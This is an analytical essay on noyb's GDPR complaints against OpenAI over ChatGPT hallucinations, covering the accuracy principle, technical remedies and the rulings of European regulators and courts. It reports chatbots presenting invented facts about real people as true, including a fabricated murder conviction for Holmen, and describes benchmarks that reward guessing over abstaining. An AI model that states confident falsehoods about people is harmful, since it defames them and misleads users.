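# Max Schrems' argument that the GDPR's accuracy principle binds hallucinating language models

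## The GDPR's accuracy rule and noyb's two complaints about ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. One of its basic principles is that this information must be accurate. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes generate false statements about real people and present them as fact, which engineers call hallucination. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy activist, and noyb, the organisation he co-founded, argue that these statements break the GDPR and that a technical inability to correct them does not excuse the company. noyb has made this argument to regulators in two complaints against OpenAI, filed in Austria in April 2024 and in Norway in March 2025.

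Schrems, born in 1987, became known for complaints against Facebook that he began as a law student. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, in cases that grew out of those complaints. noyb (from "none of your business") is a non-profit in Vienna, founded in 2017, that mostly pursues companies and leaves governments to other groups. It relies on Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets such organisations represent individuals before regulators. In October 2026 noyb listed 890 cases on its website, 408 of them pending.

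### How a false fact about a person arises

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, some of it about real people, adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit that text. When a user asks for Max Schrems' birthday, the software generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, rather than looking it up in a database. Sentences beginning "he was born on" nearly always continue with a date, so the software produces one. The date will probably be right if the training text repeated it often enough. Otherwise the probability is spread over many dates, and one of them appears in a sentence that sounds just as confident.

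*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives a statistical account of hallucination. In the opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

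Their general result compares two tasks. One is generating a true statement. The other is sorting a pile of statements, half true and half false, into the right heaps. A model's own probabilities can do the sorting, if one counts every statement above a certain probability as true, and this allows a proof that, roughly,

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

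Birthdays are hard to get right because no pattern links a name to a date, and every true date has 364 false alternatives. If sorting true birthdays from false ones is no better than chance, half are misclassified, and nearly every birthday the model generates will be false. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound is simpler. After the first stage of training, the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, one should expect false answers about at least a fifth of all the birthdays, even if the training text contains no errors.

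A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such mistakes, and developers do train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how models are scored. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, and developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess. The false birthdays therefore come partly from developers' choices, which counts against a developer's claim that nothing can be done about them.

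Missing data is only one source of error. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traced false statements back to training text, separates cases where the text contained the correct fact, cases where it contained a false claim or a fact taken out of context, and cases where it contained neither. The difference matters to anyone who wants a correction. Someone can find a false web page in the training data and delete it, but if the data contained nothing on the matter, there may be no entry to correct, and the falsehood may not be identifiable anywhere except in the model's answers.

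### What the GDPR requires

Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, and the data subject is the person the data relate to. The information does not have to be true to count as personal data, and a right to correct inaccurate personal data would make little sense if it did. Processing means almost anything done with personal data, including storing, using and disclosing them. The controller is the body that decides why and how the data are processed, and it is responsible for compliance. In noyb's complaints, the controller is OpenAI.

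The accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also obliges the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, "without delay", any data that are inaccurate in light of the purposes of the processing.

The first half of the rule requires, without qualification, that data be accurate. The second half concerns what a controller does about errors, and the word "reasonable" leaves room for argument about cost and feasibility, so a company that cannot correct its system will prefer to rely on it. The phrase about purposes affects what counts as an error. An address from 2010 is accurate in a history of where someone has lived but inaccurate on a courier's delivery list. It therefore matters legally whether ChatGPT's purpose, when somebody asks it about a person, is to inform the user or merely to produce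 plausible text.

Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with these principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it complies. The company therefore bears the burden of proving that its precautions were adequate.

Individuals also have rights of their own:

- **Access (Article 15).** A person can find out whether a controller processes data about them, obtain a copy, and learn who has received the data. If the data came from somewhere else, the controller must also hand over any available information about the source.
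- **Rectification (Article 16).** A person can demand the correction of inaccurate data "without undue delay". This article does not repeat the words "every reasonable step", so on its face it is stricter than the principle behind it.
- **Erasure (Article 17).** A person can demand deletion on certain grounds, for instance that the processing was unlawful. The right gives way where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. Article 16 contains no such exception.

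A controller has one month to respond to a request under any of these articles. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension within the first month.

### The Austrian complaint: a wrong date of birth

noyb filed its first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed "public figure". The secret did not last the day. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, a newsletter for Fortune, reported that Schrems had confirmed that he was the complainant.

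ChatGPT repeatedly produced wrong dates in response to questions about Schrems' birthday, and noyb thinks users should have been told instead that it lacked the data. On 4 December 2023 Schrems sent OpenAI a request about his data. OpenAI replied about nine weeks later, on 7 February 2024, which was in time only if the company had notified him of an extension. It refused to erase or rectify the date. It could offer an output filter, which blocks or alters an answer before the user sees it but leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI explained that the filter could not block the date of birth without also blocking other information about Schrems, and that this would harm the public's right to be informed.

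This last point resembles Article 17's exception for freedom of information, and it has some force as an answer to a demand for erasure. It is a weak answer to a demand for rectification, since a correct birthday would inform the public better than a wrong one. OpenAI had already given much the same technical explanation to the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about a false ChatGPT biography, as his lawyer Gawronski (2023) told Poland's regulator in August 2023 in *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data*.

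The complaint also concerned access to personal data. According to the accompanying press release, noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed on Schrems, their sources or their recipients. In the release, Maartje de Graaf, a data protection lawyer at noyb, argued that a company can at least keep records of its training data and so have some idea of where information came from. OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June 2024, which noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, describes as seemingly still incomplete.

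noyb asked the Austrian authority to find a breach of Articles 5(1)(d) and 15, to order OpenAI to give Schrems access to his data and to erase or rectify the false date, and to impose a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, as Meyer pointed out. The complaint contains no request for a ban on ChatGPT, although de Graaf's position in the press release, that a system unable to produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals, goes a good way further than the orders noyb sought.

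### The Norwegian complaint: an invented murder conviction

The second complaint concerns a far more harmful error than a wrong birthday. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. ChatGPT described a father whose sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020. It said a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison, the maximum in Norway.

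No court has ever convicted Holmen of anything. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to a real gap between his sons. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the text and believe it.

noyb argues that the true details make the breach worse because they tie the invented story to an identifiable man. It is harder to establish how those details got into the answer. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had run several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, which produced more stories, all incorrect. It acknowledged that these earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The matching details therefore do not prove that OpenAI's training data contained anything about the Holmen family. Some may have come from the other searches, and Trondheim is large enough to turn up by chance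 in a made-up story about a Norwegian. noyb said that the company "doesn't reply to access requests", so nobody outside it can find out.

noyb (2025) filed the complaint on 20 March 2025 with Datatilsynet, the data protection authority of Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. The legal argument takes up three short paragraphs and relies only on Article 5(1)(d). noyb argues that OpenAI violated the accuracy principle because ChatGPT's output was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy. noyb does not identify a particular step that OpenAI neglected. Article 5(2) may relieve it of the need to, but the regulator still has to work out what a reasonable developer would have done.

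noyb's requests are more specific in the second complaint. It asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data during the investigation, and it suggested a fine. noyb did not ask for ChatGPT to be taken off the market in either complaint.

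Most of the complaint's remaining pages concern jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin. noyb directed the complaint at the American company instead. It argued that the Dublin office, which opened in September 2023, was mainly a sales operation, with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn and no real power over the language model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has both complaints anyway, and they are still pending according to noyb's records.

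When Holmen wrote to OpenAI himself, the company first replied with what noyb calls a "template-answer". In a statement reported by the BBC, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing the complaint and researching ways to reduce hallucinations, and that the case concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Joakim Söderberg, another of noyb's lawyers, called the notice clearly insufficient.

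The point about search is more substantial. Search adds text from current web pages to the model's input, so an answer about a person no longer has to come from training alone, and noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped describing Holmen as a murderer. But search does not change the trained model. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), its release on the Norwegian case, noyb maintains that the false data may still be in the model and that Holmen cannot be sure they are gone unless the entire model is retrained.

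## Why noyb says technical impossibility is no excuse

noyb did not try to prove OpenAI wrong about its own technology. When the company wrote that it could not correct Schrems' birthday, noyb took it at its word and treated the reply as an admission. The reasoning, in paragraphs 26 to 31 of the Austrian complaint, has five premises:

1. What ChatGPT states about Schrems' date of birth is personal data, because it relates to an identifiable man.
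2. The date is false.
3. Schrems told OpenAI so.
4. OpenAI neither erased nor rectified it.
5. If a company's software cannot comply with the law, that makes the processing unlawful, "never the law inapplicable".

noyb concludes that OpenAI has breached Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle. The first four premises concern one man and one date, and they are hard to dispute. Nearly everything depends on the fifth.

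OpenAI could have complied with the GDPR. The fifth premise therefore does not violate the old legal maxim that nobody can be bound to do the impossible, even if it seems to. By its own account, OpenAI could have blocked every answer about Schrems, but it could not get his birthday right while still answering other questions about him. Similarly, an emission limit still applies to a factory that cannot run below it, and the owner has to change the factory or close it.

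### A narrow claim and a broad one

The narrow claim is that OpenAI must correct or delete this particular date. The fifth premise would apply to any falsehood about anybody, and noyb drew the broad conclusion in the press release. A system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results, de Graaf said, "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". ChatGPT could still help with homework, where noyb thinks errors may be tolerable, but it could no longer tell users who somebody is. The statement of the law in Meyer's article is also de Graaf's, so the broad claim is best credited to her and to noyb.

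In the Austrian complaint, noyb paraphrased Article 5(1)(d) as a duty to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. The paraphrase left out the qualifications that the controller must take "every reasonable step" and that accuracy depends on the purposes of the processing. noyb restored only the first in its Norwegian complaint a year later.

The narrow claim doesn't depend on the omission. With the missing words restored, the regulator has to ask whether OpenAI failed to take a reasonable step for Schrems, and OpenAI has to show that it did not. The broad claim is harder to defend, because a developer might take every reasonable step and still have a chatbot that sometimes gets people wrong. The second half of the rule would then give no ground for a ban. De Graaf could rely instead on the first half, which requires accuracy without qualification, but then every false sentence about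 a person would be a breach, however careful the developer had been.

### Filters, disclaimers and free expression

noyb's objection to output filters is that they hide a false statement without correcting it. In its 2025 release, noyb argued that the GDPR "applies to internal data just as much as to shared data". Kleanthi Sardeli, another of its lawyers, said that AI companies cannot hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

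This is a good answer if the model contains a false date. That is doubtful for a birthday, since the model may contain only a spread of probabilities and no record of when Schrems was born. The French law professor Christakis reports in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (2024) that regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data at all. Whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy duty is "the open doctrinal question of this decade", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

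noyb's argument about disclaimers is stronger. Sardeli said that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". A warning may lead a user to check an answer, but it does nothing for the person described if the user doesn't check. OpenAI also says in its terms that output may not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts", and in the Norwegian complaint noyb reads this as an acknowledgement that the model cannot comply with Article 5(1)(d). That reading goes too far, because a company that had taken every reasonable step could truthfully publish the same sentence.

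The third defence is freedom of expression. OpenAI had argued that a complete block on Schrems would also violate its "freedom to inform", as Christakis quotes from the complaint. noyb answers that freedom of expression does not cover false statements of fact. That doesn't quite address OpenAI's argument, which was that the only way to suppress the wrong birthday would suppress true statements as well. If OpenAI had a more precise tool, the defence would fail whatever one thinks about free expression.

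### Can OpenAI correct a false statement?

Under OpenAI's privacy policy at the time of the Austrian complaint, people could request a correction if ChatGPT had generated "factually inaccurate information about them", according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI faces a complaint in the EU* (2024). OpenAI warned in the policy that it might not be able to correct every inaccuracy because of the technical complexity of its models. It offered to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's output instead, which does not help someone who wants ChatGPT to describe them correctly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, the removal form might limit the damage but would not solve the problem.

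The simplest output filter looks for a name in the answer and blocks the answer if it finds one. It works immediately and costs almost nothing, but it blocks true statements along with false ones. Magnussen and Böhme's *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* describes the case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser who had confessed in court and as a con man who defrauded widows, crimes he had reported on. A filter then stopped Copilot from using his name, which may keep readers and employers from finding his work.

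A more selective filter could use a second language model to check answers for a particular false claim. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this works. Martin Monperrus, a researcher in Stockholm, asked dozens of models for his own biography and marked the false statements by hand. He then gave five models these biographies and a list of the falsehoods, and asked which falsehoods each biography contained. Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview found 88% of them, and 99% of its reports were correct. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 34%, and three quarters of its reports were wrong.

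OpenAI may have been right in February 2024 that it had no practical way to block only the birthday, but that is much harder to believe now. A name filter could pick out the answers that mention someone who has complained, and a strong model could check only those answers against the correct facts, which would keep the cost down. About one falsehood in eight would still get through if Monperrus' figures carried over, and a checker that works from a list will miss any false claim the list doesn't cover.

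Web search ended the false story about Holmen, but it helps most with people who have reliable pages about them and least with private individuals, who may have no pages at all. The pages can also mislead. Copilot had access to Microsoft's search engine when it falsely said that Bernklau had committed crimes he had reported on.

Search also does not delete old answers. noyb pointed out that Holmen's original conversation still existed after the update. Deleting a stored conversation is ordinary data management, so the limitations of language models do not excuse a failure to do it.

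**Training a model to decline.** A developer can also train a model to say that it lacks the data, which is what noyb wanted ChatGPT to do about Schrems' birthday. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should name a confidence threshold *t*, award one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

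*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses nearly nine points on average. A developer who tunes a model to such a test has every reason to stop it guessing.

OpenAI's own results show how much difference declining makes. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small models on it:

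| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The newer model made about two thirds fewer errors, while its share of correct answers fell by only two percentage points. In the same post, the researchers argued that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. OpenAI published this on its own website, which makes its plea of technical impossibility harder to defend, although a quarter of the newer model's answers were still wrong.

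SimpleQA tests general knowledge, and figures on claims about people are scarcer. noyb's evidence in 2024 was a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time, but those numbers came from a test of summarising documents. A better measure is FActScore, in which a model writes biographies and graders check each claim separately. In 2025, OpenAI reported false-claim rates on FActScore from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven of its models with web browsing switched off. Even at the lowest rate, a biography with 30 claims would contain about one false claim. The people in FActScore have Wikipedia articles, so I would expect worse results for someone like Holmen.

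Monperrus's test is closer to an ordinary person's case, though as a professor he has left more traces online than most people. He sent each model the same request, "biography of Martin Monperrus", through the developers' programming interfaces rather than their chat websites. Of the 33 models for which he lists results, 13 made no false statements, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro preview made four and Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards. GPT-4 gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981.

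The test covered one man and counted one answer per model, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none, which could easily be chance. The longest biography was also eight times as long as the shortest, and a short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, 13 of the biographies had no errors, which makes it hard to believe that language models cannot produce accurate text about a little-known person.

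Models have improved since, but their knowledge still has large gaps. The most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a current test of knowledge across professional fields, is Claude Fable 5.1, which answers 68% of the questions correctly. For the rest, it can either decline to answer or give a wrong answer.

Editing and unlearning change the model itself. In editing, engineers adjust some of the model's internal numbers so that it outputs the right date when asked for Schrems' birthday. In unlearning, they train the model further to make a chosen statement less probable, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Either would meet noyb's objection that a filter only hides the problem.

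It is difficult to know what to change. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) points out that unlearning methods require somebody to have already identified the facts to remove. He built a method for finding them that compares the probability a model assigns to the true fact about a person with the probabilities of false alternatives, over several wordings of the same question. Testing it on 200 people and 15 models, he found that larger models had memorised more, and that models had memorised more about people with a larger presence on the web.

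For a well-known person, engineers could use this to find which associations to work on. But if a model is no more likely to give one date than another, unlearning one wrong birthday leaves 363 other wrong ones. Engineers would have to teach it the right one, which is roughly what noyb wants for Holmen when it asks for fine-tuning. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. An edit may also work for "When was Schrems born?" and fail for "How old is Schrems?".

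Magnussen and Böhme consider unlearning a starting point at best. They checked several widely cited surveys of privacy research on language models and found that none mentioned the accuracy of personal data. Researchers have mostly worked on stopping models from leaking true information, so there is little evidence on how reliably anyone can correct a false statement about a person.

The most drastic remedy is full retraining, which means removing the offending text and training a new model from scratch. noyb raises it because OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so the story about Holmen could be in the training data. If it is, retraining without that conversation would remove its influence. Retraining for one complaint would be extremely expensive, but developers train new models regularly and could handle many deletions at once. The people concerned would then have to wait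 for the next model, although the GDPR requires correction "without delay".

Retraining is less certain to fix the problem than noyb suggests. If ChatGPT invented the murders because it had too little information about Holmen, a new model trained on perfectly accurate text could still invent something else about him. For errors of that kind, having the model decline to answer is a better remedy than retraining it on accurate text.

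### What better tools do to the argument

Better tools strengthen the narrow claim. OpenAI can check answers about Schrems or train the model not to guess, so a regulator no longer has to choose between leaving a wrong birthday in place and removing him from ChatGPT. Once these measures are available at a bearable cost, it is hard to argue that they are not reasonable steps. A filter that reliably replaced the wrong date with the right one might not satisfy noyb, but it would give Schrems most of what he asked for.

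The same progress weakens the broad claim. De Graaf's conclusion rests on the premise that companies were "currently unable" to make chatbots comply, and each improvement makes that less true. noyb can reply that some false statements remain and that the GDPR contains no permitted error rate. That reply depends on the strict reading of accuracy, under which a chatbot that gets one claim in a thousand wrong is as unlawful as one that gets one in three wrong.

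## What European regulators and courts have said and decided

On 24 May 2024, less than four weeks after noyb filed its Austrian complaint, the EU's data protection authorities published their joint view of ChatGPT in the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The report supports much of noyb's argument. Several of the authorities had been investigating OpenAI since 2023, but no single one was in charge because the company had no establishment in the EU at first. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities coordinate, therefore set up the taskforce to keep their work consistent.

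### The Taskforce's preliminary views

In paragraph 7, the Taskforce wrote that a company cannot invoke technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR's requirements. This is very close to noyb's premise that processing is unlawful if the software cannot comply. The Taskforce supported its statement with Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into a system when they design it. On this view, a developer who releases a chatbot that cannot correct its mistakes has created the impossibility itself. But Article 25 also requires companies to take account of the state of the art and of cost. It therefore supports a duty to do what a competent developer could have done, but that duty does not establish noyb's broad claim that a system must not generate data about people if it cannot give accurate results.

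The Taskforce was less helpful to noyb on what counts as inaccurate. It accepted that OpenAI processes data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to give accurate information. Since accuracy depends on purpose, OpenAI could argue that a wrong birthday is not inaccurate. But in a passage quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, the Taskforce also said that ChatGPT's outputs, including information about individuals, are "likely to be taken as factually accurate by end users".

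The Taskforce did not explain how users' beliefs can change a company's purpose. It could plausibly have argued that a company whose product millions of people use to look things up can hardly deny that informing them is one of its purposes. OpenAI would have good reason to challenge this omission.

The Taskforce agreed with noyb about warnings. It wanted OpenAI to tell users that the text may be "biased or made up", but it said that such notices "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

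The Taskforce was more cautious about correction. It observed that OpenAI suggests users move "from rectification to erasure when rectification is not feasible", as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. noyb considers this a breach, but the Taskforce did not call it one. It told OpenAI to keep improving the ways people can exercise their rights, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The Taskforce did not suggest that a chatbot must stop describing people if it cannot do so accurately.

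The Taskforce's findings have limited legal weight and do not bind any regulator or court. The Taskforce called them "preliminary views", and the national investigations were still under way. According to iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards*, the Taskforce asked readers to treat the findings as a "common denominator" among the authorities. They concern the period from November 2022 to February 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much weaker models than it does now.

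Germany's federal and state authorities published guidance on 6 May 2024, under the title *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (artificial intelligence and data protection). They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI systems, but two passages also matter to developers. In the first, they say it must be possible to correct inaccurate personal data in an AI application, for instance by correcting the underlying data or fine-tuning the model. noyb later requested something similar for Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

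In the second passage, on output filters, the German authorities said that suppressing an answer does not generally amount to erasure, because the model might still hold the data in a form that someone could link to a person. They accepted that filters can still help protect people. Their view on erasure, like noyb's objection to filters, depends on whether a trained model contains personal data, which Hamburg's authority denied that July. In December 2024 the EDPB told regulators to assess this question case by case, considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model.

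### Italy's accuracy charge

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, raised the accuracy issue more than a year before noyb did. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Most of its reasons did not concern hallucination, but it did object that ChatGPT's information does not always match the facts and that OpenAI was therefore processing inaccurate personal data. In the announcement published by VareseNews (2023), the Garante gave this objection one sentence and did not discuss purposes or reasonable steps.

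Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions for lifting the ban. The third required OpenAI to offer people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, a tool for correcting inaccurate personal data. If the state of the art made correction impossible, OpenAI had to offer erasure instead.

The Garante thus accepted that correction might be impossible, but in that case it required OpenAI to erase the data. noyb's position is stricter, because it insists on rectification. OpenAI's later reply to Schrems would have failed even the Italian test, because the company refused both to correct his birthday and to erase it.

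OpenAI met this condition only in part. It told the Garante on 28 April 2023 that it had created a form for objections and erasure and was still researching rectification. People who wanted a correction could use the same form or send an email. ChatGPT became available in Italy again at the end of the month.

By November 2023 OpenAI was saying that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's output. It repeated this at a hearing in Rome on 11 April 2024. Yet in its February 2024 reply to Schrems, it offered him only a filter. OpenAI may have had reason to think that fine-tuning would not work for a birthday. But it had told one regulator that it sometimes corrected errors this way, so another regulator, in deciding whether OpenAI took "every reasonable step", could reasonably ask whether it had tried to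 do so for Schrems.

On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally charged OpenAI with several breaches of the GDPR, including a breach of the accuracy principle. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case, records the company's defence:

- ChatGPT had warned users about inaccurate answers since its launch.
- A study from November 2023 had found that OpenAI's models hallucinated less than those of its main competitors.
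- It was not technically possible to make a language model 100% accurate.
- OpenAI was working on accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, and not because anyone should rely on it as an accurate source.

Under the Taskforce's view of warnings, the first point fails, at least as a complete defence. The second is some evidence of effort, although a company can do better than its competitors and still neglect a reasonable step. The third is probably right, but it helps OpenAI only against noyb's broad claim, not against a request to correct one known error. The last point is about purpose, and the same reply applies as before, that people rely on ChatGPT for facts and OpenAI knows it.

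### The fine and its annulment

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found five breaches:

1. OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
2. It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it launched ChatGPT.
3. Its privacy policy did not properly inform people about that training.
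4. It did not check users' ages.
5. It had not properly carried out an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The Garante made no finding on accuracy. It wrote that the legal question was far from resolved and that OpenAI was still developing its countermeasures. It therefore classified the alleged inaccuracy as a continuing infringement that had not ended when OpenAI became established in Ireland on 15 February 2024. In the Garante's view, only Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) could lead the case from that date, so it sent the DPC that part of the file. Even if the fine had survived, it would not have been a precedent for noyb's argument.

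The decision comes closest to noyb's view of impossibility in a passage about age checks. The Garante held that the lack of an agreed European standard for verifying age did not excuse OpenAI's failure to check users' ages. Elsewhere it rejected a plea of limited resources, reasoning that a company must have the means its business requires. Both points could apply to accuracy, but asking users for their age is easier than stopping a language model from inventing things.

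On 18 March 2026 Damiana Colla, a judge at Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision. She upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was the wrong authority. Her judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), starts from the one-stop shop in Article 56, which gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment.

The GDPR doesn't specify what happens if a company acquires its first EU establishment while an authority elsewhere is already investigating it. Colla relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is not binding law but which she treated as an authoritative guide. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the country of the new establishment unless the first authority has already taken a final decision.

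The outcome then depended on the dates. The Garante was entitled to open its case when it did, on 26 January 2024, but it should have transferred the case when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February. Instead, it kept the case and issued a fine more than eight months later.

In its defence, the Garante accepted that jurisdiction over continuing infringements had moved to Ireland, but claimed it could still punish those completed before 15 February, such as the failure to report a data breach within 72 hours. It relied on the EDPB's statement that the questions in its opinion related "mainly" to continuing infringements. Colla pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the EDPB as merely observing that a long-running infringement is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment.

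She also objected on practical grounds that if the right authority depended on the type of infringement, someone would have to examine the merits before knowing who was entitled to do so. Different authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as happened when the Garante sent only some of its charges to Ireland.

Colla also considered the exceptions, which let a national authority act alone if a case concerns only its own country, if it urgently needs to protect people, or if the lead authority declines to take the case. None of them applied. Other authorities that had been investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Dublin.

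She did not examine the remaining nine grounds, so the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI committed any of the five breaches. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary from June, says these will presumably go to the DPC as well. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the annulled decision was the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period. The Garante wanted to read the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. Three months later, ADVANT Nctm described the Italian proceedings as closed "for now" and mentioned no appeal.

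### Who decides noyb's complaints

The Rome judgment makes it harder for noyb to argue that OpenAI's Dublin office is a formality and that the Austrian and Norwegian authorities can decide its complaints themselves. noyb filed both complaints after 15 February 2024, so on Colla's reasoning they belonged in Ireland from the start. The Garante's theory would not have helped noyb either, because the Garante treated inaccuracy as a continuing infringement and sent it to the DPC in Dublin.

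Schrems' complaint about access to his data differs slightly because OpenAI answered his request on 7 February 2024, eight days before the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary. Under the Garante's theory, the Austrian regulator might have treated the inadequate answer as a completed breach and kept that part of the case. It could not do so if Colla is right to reject that theory.

Her judgment doesn't address noyb's main point because nobody in Rome argued it. The Garante accepted Ireland as the lead from 15 February 2024, and Colla relied on the DPC's recognition without asking who in Dublin makes decisions about ChatGPT. Another EDPB opinion, adopted in February 2024, gives noyb some support. It says that a company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if that office decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to implement those decisions.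 If OpenAI makes these decisions in California, it may have no main establishment in the EU, and each national authority could act on its own.

OpenAI told the Garante that since 15 February 2024 its Irish company has been the contracting party for users in the European Economic Area, and that it acts as a controller or as a processor (a body that handles data on a controller's behalf). The Dublin office is therefore more than a mailing address, but a subsidiary can sign contracts with users without having any say in how engineers train the model. Colla also called the Irish company OpenAI's "single" establishment, a term that appears alongside "main" in Article 56, and OpenAI could argue that the test for a main establishment doesn't apply to a single one. A Rome court's view does not bind authorities in Vienna, Oslo or Dublin, so noyb could still raise the point elsewhere.

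Both complaints are still pending before the DPC. By December 2026, Schrems had been waiting for 31 months and Holmen for 20. The DPC also has the accuracy file from Italy, so it could examine all three together.

The Austrian and Norwegian authorities still have some influence. Under Article 60, the DPC must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. The Norwegian authority could in principle also use the urgency exception to impose a temporary measure of up to three months. noyb asked it for a temporary limit on the processing of Holmen's data, but ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, which makes urgency difficult to show.

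### Proposals to amend the GDPR

The law may change before the DPC decides. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. ADVANT Nctm still treated its outcome as open in June 2026. The Commission proposed no change to the accuracy principle or the right to rectification, but two of its proposals would affect noyb's argument.

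One is a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would count as personal data for a company only if it could identify the person using means it was reasonably likely to use. This would make little difference to whether ChatGPT's answers about people count as personal data, because an answer that gives Holmen's full name, home town and family details identifies him to OpenAI and to anyone else who reads it.

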